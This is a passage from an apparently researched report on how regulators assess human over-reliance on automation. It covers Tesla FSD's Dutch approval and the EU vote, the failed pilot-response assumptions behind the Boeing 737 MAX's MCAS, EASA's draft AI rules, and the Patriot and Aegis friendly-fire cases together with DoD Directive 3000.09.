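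Traficom also describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's main way of managing risk. It views FSD positively overall and thinks it often makes safer decisions than a person, but it worries about what happens when FSD makes a sudden mistake. A driver with their hands in their lap has to find the wheel, possibly while the system is turning it, and keep watching the traffic. According to Traficom, the driver also needs to anticipate mistakes because the system can react faster than a person, but this is hard for someone who has seen it make very few.

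RDW's public account gives no figure for how often drivers miss those mistakes. The closest evidence is a study on Tesla's dashboard, which recorded where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Tesla counted a driver as aware if they glanced at least once at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the car's screen.

| Direction of lane change | Aware, driving manually | Aware, using FSD |
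|---|---|---|
| Left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

This is weak evidence, though Tesla calls it "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency". First, the drivers were Tesla's own engineering staff, trained to use the system with as little input as possible, although Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained people gave consistent results. Second, Tesla counted a glance at the screen as a safety check whether the driver was looking for a car in the blind spot or reading the map. Third, the study counted only glances. To measure over-reliance, Tesla would have needed some bad lane changes and a count of how many the drivers stopped.

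### The question about weeks and months

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Several concern the monitoring system, including whether it can tell that a driver is holding a phone, how accurate it is, and how much hands-off driving slows people's reactions. Others cover driving at night, testing in other countries and the American investigations. The last question, which is the most important here, is how RDW had assessed over-reliance, overconfidence and foreseeable misuse over days, weeks and months of use.

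In its June explanation, RDW addresses some of the nine. It describes the testing and data checks, and says that Tesla must for now report monthly instead of yearly. The explanation does not mention prolonged use. RDW says that commercial secrecy limits what it can publish, so it may have covered prolonged use in the confidential part of the file, but it is hard to see what evidence it could have had. No ordinary European owner had used FSD before the approval, so nobody could have observed one getting used to it. American owners had used it for years, but RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

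That warning applies to evidence for FSD as well as evidence against it. RDW can fairly say that crashes in Texas or California are weak evidence about the software it approved. But most of the customer evidence on Tesla's dashboard is also North American, including its headline result that cars on FSD have 40–69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla also concedes that these comparisons do not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or driving difficulty, so FSD will look safer than it is if owners switch it on for the easy stretches.

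Tesla's safety statistics became a political issue in June. Independent researchers called the figures Tesla had given RDW misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, replied that one could doubt Tesla's claim but that it had played no part in RDW's assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). RDW also denied that Tesla had misled it. If the minister is right, the approval depends on the European data, which came from test cars.

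### What 24 million kilometres can show

RDW also points to experience since the approval, saying that by mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

If this means that nobody died in those 24 million km, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 24 million, or 125 deaths per billion km. About 700 people die on Dutch roads each year, and motor vehicles there cover about 140 billion km a year, so the normal rate is around 5 deaths per billion km. The record is therefore compatible with a system 25 times as deadly as normal Dutch traffic.

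Twenty-four million km without a death is too short a record to show whether FSD is safe or dangerous. At the average rate of 5 deaths per billion km, one would expect 0.12 deaths over that distance, so a fleet of average cars with no automation would have an 89% chance of no deaths. Lowering the upper bound on FSD's death rate to that average would take 600 million km without a death, or between four and five years at the fleet's early pace. A system exactly as safe as average would probably fail this test, because one would expect three deaths over 600 million km. The average is also an easy benchmark for new cars, since it includes old cars, motorcycles and every kind of road.

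RDW doesn't define "relevant". If the word covers every crash that injured someone, the clean record is much more informative than if it covers only fatal crashes, because injuries are far more common than deaths. If it covers only crashes that RDW blames on the system, a crash in which the driver failed to correct an error might not count. It's also unclear whether FSD was switched on for all 24 million km.

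The 24 million km also average only 600 km for each of the 40,000 cars, which is a few long trips, so the drivers in this sample had had little time to grow complacent. Monthly reports could eventually show whether complacency develops, but only if they follow the same drivers over time and compare how often warnings, late takeovers and near misses occur in a driver's first thousand kilometres and in their twentieth thousand. A monthly count of incidents across a growing fleet would mix new users with experienced ones and could completely hide any increase.

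### The other member states

Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by 12 June, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Other countries held back, mostly over speed. Drivers could set FSD to travel up to 50% above the limit it had detected. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless this feature was removed, GoAuto (2026) reported. According to Traficom, Tesla offers the setting because the car sometimes misreads the limit and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic that doesn't. Traficom accepted that the setting gives flexibility but noted that it also lets people speed on purpose.

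In the autumn Tesla agreed to cut the margin to 10%, which RDW approved on 3 November, and the setting now returns to zero every time the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that Germany had made both changes a condition of its support, and that ten member states had approved the system by then. France, which had refused the system in July, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Loupia, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*, 2026).

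The committee is due to meet on 15 December 2026, after two changes of date. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a vote is on the committee's draft agenda for the first time. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can have EU-wide approval.

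The member states have won real concessions, and a lower speed gives the driver more time to react. But the publicly known conditions address only the speed setting and the name, and ETSC's question about months of use does not seem to have delayed any member state's vote.

ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the committee approves the exemption, EU law obliges the Commission to propose matching changes to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. An exemption that RDW granted on evidence from trained drivers would then shape the general rule. ETSC complains that this is being decided in a closed committee, where outsiders have no formal chance to object.

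### How the American regulator finds over-reliance

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Its staff open a preliminary evaluation, which they may upgrade to a more detailed engineering analysis. A confirmed defect usually leads to a recall. If NHTSA doubts that the repair works, it can open an inquiry into the recall.

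Unlike type approval, this route has produced an official finding that a design let drivers rely on it too much. NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars (recall 23V-838) and accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla therefore had to fix a defect even though drivers in such crashes had ignored the instructions.

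The fix was a software update. Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the update was effective (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Cars with the update had continued to crash, and NHTSA's first tests of them had raised concerns. Tesla had also said that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. This is an odd way to treat over-reliance, because the drivers who trust the system most have the least reason to accept a restriction on it.

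One of NHTSA's two further investigations into FSD concerns poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which glare or something in the air, such as dust or fog, impaired the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 2.4 million cars.

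The other investigation concerns traffic violations, such as driving through red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. By December 2025 NHTSA had received 62 complaints and found 14 relevant crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. If so, the crash may be a case of over-reliance, but it would be a mistake to blame a driver's inattention for a crash that no amount of supervision could have prevented.

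NHTSA also told Tesla to state, for each incident, how many days the car had been equipped with FSD and how many miles it had driven with the system on. NHTSA did not mention complacency, but testing for it would require these figures. With the same totals for the whole fleet, which NHTSA also requested, an analyst could work out whether incidents per mile rise as owners gain experience. This request is the closest either regulator has come to addressing ETSC's question. Correspondence published by NHTSA (2026) shows that Tesla obtained extensions to 13 April 2026 for its answers about its own tests and software changes.

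### Crashes that nobody reports

The American route works only if the regulator hears about crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered makers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't regulate, examined this reporting after two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that NHTSA's data is probably incomplete. Ford's cars don't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying, so the company can be slow to learn of one. Makers also differ widely in how many incidents they report and where they get their information.

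Tesla has filed about 85% of the crash reports. That share depends on how many people use its system and how well the system works, but also on the quality of the data its cars send back. A maker whose cars send back detailed data learns about more of its crashes than one that has to wait to hear from a lawyer, so a regulator that ranked makers by the number of reports would penalise those that monitor their cars most closely.

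Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. One fatal FSD crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects poor visibility.

No US federal rule sets what a car must record about its Level 2 system, and the government dropped a planned one in 2025. NTSB found that, without such a rule, information about crashes involving these systems is inconsistent and often unavailable to police, safety investigators, regulators and even carmakers. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) argues that the EU has no equivalent of NTSB to investigate these systems independently once they are on the road.

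A crash in Katy, Texas, shows why the records matter. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using a driving assistance system. Early news coverage, including ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), described a Tesla "using an automated driving feature". In July, NTSB confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

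Classifying the crash as over-reliance in June would have been wrong, or at least premature, because the driver had intervened. But the override doesn't fully explain the crash, since a driver may override a system deliberately, by accident, or while believing that the software is still in charge. The last would be a failure of design as well as of driving. Investigators need a record of what the driver did with the controls and what the car was displaying at the time. If the manufacturer holds the only copy, they also need a right to see it, because the manufacturer has an interest in what they conclude.

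### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Regulators could worry less about individual lapses if the total number of crashes were clearly falling. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Cars with automatic emergency braking and similar features crash less, but adding a system that also steers did not seem to reduce crashes further.

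This result is limited partly because it comes from older and simpler systems than FSD. Insurance and crash records show which features a car had, but usually not whether the driver had switched them on, so a benefit on the few miles where people use a system can be undetectable in data that includes all the miles where they don't. The finding is also a lack of evidence for a benefit, not evidence of harm. If steering assistance prevents some crashes by keeping tired drivers in their lane and causes others by letting alert drivers lose focus, the two effects could cancel out and leave the total number of crashes unchanged.

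In its first statement on the approval, RDW described FSD as safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver so strictly. By June, RDW was describing it as "at least as safe as" those systems. RDW has maintained throughout that driver assistance contributes to road safety when people use it properly. ETSC cited the IIHS result against this claim and asked for the evidence. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* told governments that none was public.

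The two positions conflict less than they appear to. IIHS compared cars with partial automation to cars with only crash-avoidance features. RDW compared one kind of partial automation to others. The exemption requires only that the new technology be no less safe than what the rules already allow, so FSD could qualify without preventing any crashes.

IIHS's evidence puts in doubt RDW's broader claim that these systems improve road safety, and the claim holds only for drivers who use them properly. Some drivers don't. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel. Those were American cars with American software, and RDW may be right that the European version would have caught the sleeping drivers.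 RDW's monthly reports could show whether the European version does catch such drivers, if RDW published them.

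## How does aviation test its assumptions about pilots?

An aircraft maker has to state in writing what it expects pilots to do when a system fails, because that expectation helps determine how reliable the system must be. The regulator can then test the assumption before the first passenger flight. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted assumptions that turned out to be wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes.

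### How the crew lowers the rating of a failure

Before certification, the maker works out how each system could fail and rates the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. By convention, a major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

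The manufacturer rates a fault by its expected outcome after the crew has responded. A fault that would destroy the aircraft without pilot action can therefore count as "major" if the manufacturer assumes the pilots will notice and correct it in time. Relying on the crew in this way is often reasonable. Pilots repeatedly rehearse an engine failure on take-off, for example, and a design that never needed their help would be more complicated and could fail in new ways.

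But the assumption can ask a great deal of them. Let λ be the rate at which the fault occurs and *q* the chance that the crew fails to correct it. If an uncorrected fault means a crash, crashes occur at a rate of

λ × *q*.

If λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure, keeping crashes to one in a billion hours requires *q* to be at most 10⁻⁴. Crews would then have to respond correctly at least 9,999 times in 10,000. By the rule of three, an examiner would need about 30,000 simulator trials without a miss to demonstrate that.

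When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it did not ask Boeing to estimate the probability of pilot error. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

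### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, part of the tail. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and a high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could counter it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

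Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would:

- readily recognise the problem and counter it with the normal controls;
- need no exceptional skill or strength to do so;
- immediately trim away the extra force on the control column;
- follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabilizer, which includes flipping two switches to cut off the electric trim.

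Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the underlying fault that made MCAS misfire. A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the accidents therefore had to pick out the trim problem from several others that the simulator pilots did not face. In 2016 Boeing revised how MCAS worked at low speed, had pilots assess it in the simulator again and left the hazard rating unchanged.

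Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator trial, and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, so the trial should have worried Boeing more than it did. Boeing also left MCAS out of the manual it gave to airline pilots.

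### Two crashes and a recovery

The NTSB describes three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut off the electric trim. He switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way using manual trim.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but only partly for the last few movements. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

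Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. Flight data show that the electric trim was working again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated once more, and 157 people died in the crash.

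Boeing's safety case needed recovery from the fault to be close to certain, and the Lion Air crew that recovered showed only that it was possible. If crews failed to recover once in every 10,000 encounters with the fault, two crashes would correspond to about 20,000 encounters. The Ethiopian crash is particularly strong evidence against Boeing's assumptions, because the FAA had published the recovery procedure by then and the crew took its central step.

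Boeing and the FAA trusted too much in pilots as a safeguard. The pilots did not over-trust MCAS. Many had never heard of it, and the Lion Air crew spent much of the flight counteracting it. The NTSB stressed that its 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It didn't need to, because the assumption about how pilots would respond had failed whether or not another crew would have done better.

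### What the United States changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other makers to reassess any failure for which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert the crew might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also wanted the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions and require makers to use them. The other recommendations were to warn foreign regulators and to develop displays that help pilots find the most urgent problem.

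The difficulty with multiple alerts was not new. FAA researchers had written in 1996 that secondary warnings could hide the main failure.

Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. The U.S. Code section *Pilot training requirements* now requires the FAA to review a manufacturer's training proposals independently. Until the FAA has set the training requirements, a manufacturer may not offer buyers rebates linked to how much training their pilots will need. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave Boeing a financial reason to assume that pilots needed little training.

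The law also requires makers to use realistic pilot response times, based on test data or other technical validation and on the consensus of human-factors experts. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues the necessary regulations. In February 2021, the FAA was just starting a literature review on how long pilots take to respond to alerts, according to an agency presentation (FAA, 2021). The guidance that let makers assume pilots would respond appropriately dated from 1988.

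New airliners must also have alerting systems that help crews prioritise, but Congress exempted designs whose makers had applied for certification before the law passed. It also banned flying any MAX without additional FAA-approved safety features, starting three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, a larger version.

### When pilots over-trust the aircraft

Pilots can also rely on automation that is no longer active, as happened on Asiana Airlines flight 214. On 6 July 2013 its crew was approaching San Francisco in a Boeing 777, too high and in clear weather. The captain at the controls selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer maintained speed, but he thought it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The speed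 fell more than 30 knots below target before the crew tried to abort the landing, and the aircraft hit a seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach and poor monitoring of airspeed, but it also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training did not adequately explain how the autothrottle behaved. Pilots from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had noticed the same behavior about two years earlier while certifying the Boeing 787. They called it inconsistent from a pilot's perspective but accepted that the rules did not forbid it.

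An earlier low-speed alert might have saved Asiana 214. Another alert on the Lion Air flight would probably have made things worse.

### Who has the final say?

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far the computer should restrain the pilot. On a modern Airbus, the software normally stops the pilot from exceeding set limits, such as a maximum bank angle. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft resist such manoeuvres, but the pilot can override the resistance with enough force on the controls.

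Airbus's approach protects against pilots' mistakes, but pilots may come to rely on that protection even when it has stopped working. In 2009, ice blocked the speed probes on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. French investigators found that the crew could not quickly diagnose the problem from the series of failure messages. The NTSB later compared this difficulty with the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

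Boeing's approach depends on pilots knowing what they are overriding. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down, but MCAS bypassed this cut-out. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither philosophy is safe in every case, and that a maker that departs from its own philosophy should explain the change to pilots who learned the old one. The danger therefore comes partly from the change itself, which an examiner who looks only at the new aircraft could easily miss.

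### Who sits in the simulator?

The main US rule on flight-deck human factors is 14 CFR 25.1302, and Europe has a close counterpart, CS 25.1302. Both require that the equipment behave predictably and let trained crews do their tasks safely. As far as practicable, its design must also help crews manage errors reasonably expected in service.

Aircraft makers test their assumptions about pilots partly through simulator trials in which pilots fly realistic scenarios. Development test pilots have usually graduated from a test pilot school and flown many types of aircraft. They are good at finding faults in a design, but their success rate may be a poor guide to how an ordinary airline crew would perform at the end of a long day.

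A committee that reviewed FAA certification after the crashes recommended testing multiple failures with pilots who resemble the eventual users. Official guidance already calls for representative pilots but gives no detailed criteria for choosing them, according to *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), by the manufacturers' association GAMA. GAMA suggests recruiting from several airlines and considering experience, language and body size. Its advice is voluntary, and it admits that recruiting such a group is expensive. Even representative pilots will expect faults in a trial, as in any test where faults are planted.

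Training is supposed to make the assumptions about pilots accurate. Airline pilots need a type rating, a qualification for a particular type of aircraft. The MAX shared its rating with earlier 737s, so pilots could switch to it after a short computer course. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the FAA approved both design changes and new training when it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

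### EASA's proposals for AI

EASA is now working out how to apply this approach to AI, and published its first proposed rules in November 2025. They cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which make decisions or act under human oversight (unrelated to the SAE levels for cars). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on Level 3, "advanced automation", where the person may be elsewhere or absent.

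In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust AI, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That would have been the right question to ask about MCAS. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show that EASA has also moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors. This seems sensible, because a human-factors specialist can test for over-reliance.

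The proposals could still repeat the MAX mistake. EASA says an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A maker that overestimates how well people check could therefore avoid the scrutiny that would have exposed the error. The proposed rules also exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-industry blog post. But MCAS was rated only "major" because of Boeing's assumptions about pilots. If a maker may count on the crew's response when deciding what is catastrophic, an AI system just as dangerous could escape the exclusion.

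The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and is much less detailed than EASA's proposal. The FAA also sat, with Boeing, on the group that helped develop EASA's text, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to align their approval processes and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck technology.

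### Why other industries can't easily copy this

Aviation can assume so much competence in its pilots partly because it controls who can fly. The US statute on govinfo requires pilots on scheduled airline services to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. They also need a rating for the type of aircraft they fly, and they return to the simulator for checks, typically every six to twelve months. A pilot who fails can't fly passengers until they pass. These checks give airlines repeated measurements of the same people, which the Dutch vehicle authority lacks for drivers. A carmaker has to design for anyone with a driving licence, including people who never read the manual.

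Airlines must also report accidents and serious incidents, and flight recorders show investigators what the crew did. This is far better than the patchy reporting of crashes in partly automated cars, but it still depends on people recognising what matters. After the Lion Air crew regained control, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. Indonesian investigators later found that he had not recorded the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches.

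## What must armed forces show before they field an autonomous weapon?

Armed forces largely approve their own weapons. Carmakers answer to a vehicle authority and Boeing answers to the FAA, but the officials who decide whether an American autonomous weapon is ready work for the department that wants to use it. These officials have some advantages over a vehicle authority, because the military picks and trains its operators, writes their procedures and can order them to take a test. The military has also had weapons that can fire on their own since the 1980s, and crews using two of these weapons have killed people they should have protected.

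US policy requires evidence that an autonomous weapon works in realistic conditions and that trained people can understand it. It doesn't require the military to measure how often the crew catches the weapon's mistakes. The histories of two air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, show why that measurement matters.

### How Patriot came to shoot down friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery uses radar to detect objects in the sky, software to classify them and missiles to intercept them. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

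Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and early studies found its software unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts this history in *Patriot Wars*.

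That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about over-reliance on automation in air defence, but it had no effect.

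During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot air defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

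Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries, ordered the launchers to "ready" because he wanted them prepared. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died.

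The Army had added a human check, but it failed because the director either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do. The Asiana captain made a similar mistake about his autothrottle. A display that made the batteries' mode obvious would have helped more than telling the director to pay more attention.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He carried out an assessment for the Army after the war. The general who asked for it wanted to know how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it.

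The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found that Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy did not suit the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default. But requiring a person to approve each engagement would not have prevented some of the 2003 incidents, because in those, Kahn and colleagues note, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

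### Why the same trust can be right in one war and wrong in another

Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns among 11 missile engagements in 2003. A system that classifies nearly everything correctly can still be wrong this often when it engages, depending on the mix of friendly and hostile objects in the sky.

Let *h* be the share of tracked objects that are enemy missiles, *s* the chance that the system recognises a missile, and *f* the chance that it mistakes a friendly aircraft for one. The chance that an object labelled "missile" really is a missile is

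*hs* / [*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*].

Suppose the system recognises every missile and mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. The other numbers here are also invented:

| | Mostly friendly sky | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | 10,000 | 100 |
| Enemy missiles | 10 | 1,000 |
| Friendly aircraft labelled "missile" (expected) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a "missile" label is right | 50% | 99.99% |

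A crew that accepts every label is relying on the system appropriately in the heavy attack, but in the mostly friendly sky the same crew with the same equipment fires at one friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. Iraq in 2003 was much closer to the mostly friendly sky, with coalition aircraft flying constantly and few Iraqi missiles. Patriot's automatic logic came from a system built for something like the heavy attack.

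To judge how much a crew should trust a weapon, testers need to know both its accuracy on a test range and the mix of friends and enemies the crew will meet. They also need to retest the weapon if it moves to a war with a different mix.

### Aegis and Iran Air 655

The Navy has a similar weapon, Aegis, which can detect, identify and fire on threats without human input. Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy as leaning towards human decisions. Several sailors help identify a radar track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

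Kahn and colleagues attribute the contrast between Aegis and Patriot mainly to training and doctrine, because they consider the two systems very similar. Hawley puts more weight on design. He says Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Aegis crews can turn on automatic functions separately, such as one that identifies tracks and another that removes clutter from the screen. Both explanations are probably right, since a cautious doctrine is easier to follow when the controls allow partial automation.

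The Navy's approach didn't prevent the cruiser USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner, on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

The crew were under great stress. They were already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

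If the crew saw what Aegis displayed and didn't believe it, they relied on the system too little. If they misread the screen, a clearer display might have helped more than greater trust. In either case, a human had full authority over the decision and made it worse.

A few accidents aren't enough to establish which service's approach is safer, because the two services had different missions and nobody has published how many errors each service's crews caught. But the *Vincennes* is a good reason not to judge a weapon only by how much authority its crew has. A crew told to distrust the machine will stop some machine errors and introduce some human ones, so an assessment needs to count both.

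### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The directive permits both kinds.

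The best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government has explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level depends on context. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, and against what, without anyone having to approve each shot.

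A flexible requirement makes sense because nobody could approve every interception in a missile attack, but it is also easy to satisfy. Air-defence systems had long operated under an older rule of "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users would confidently claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

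The directive requires testing to show that the weapon functions as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. The department must test the system again after it changes, including through machine learning. This retesting requirement is stricter than any US rule for over-the-air updates to cars.

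The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A strict examiner could have cited these requirements to reject the setup that killed the F-18 pilot, in which an order to get ready caused a launch.

The services must also teach operators and commanders what the weapon can and can't do, through training and doctrine, and must periodically review that training and doctrine. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must use it with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 revision kept this duty.

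Finally, some autonomous weapons need a senior review. Three officials, including the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. Before fielding, they must confirm that the interface, doctrine and training have been shown to let people exercise the required judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

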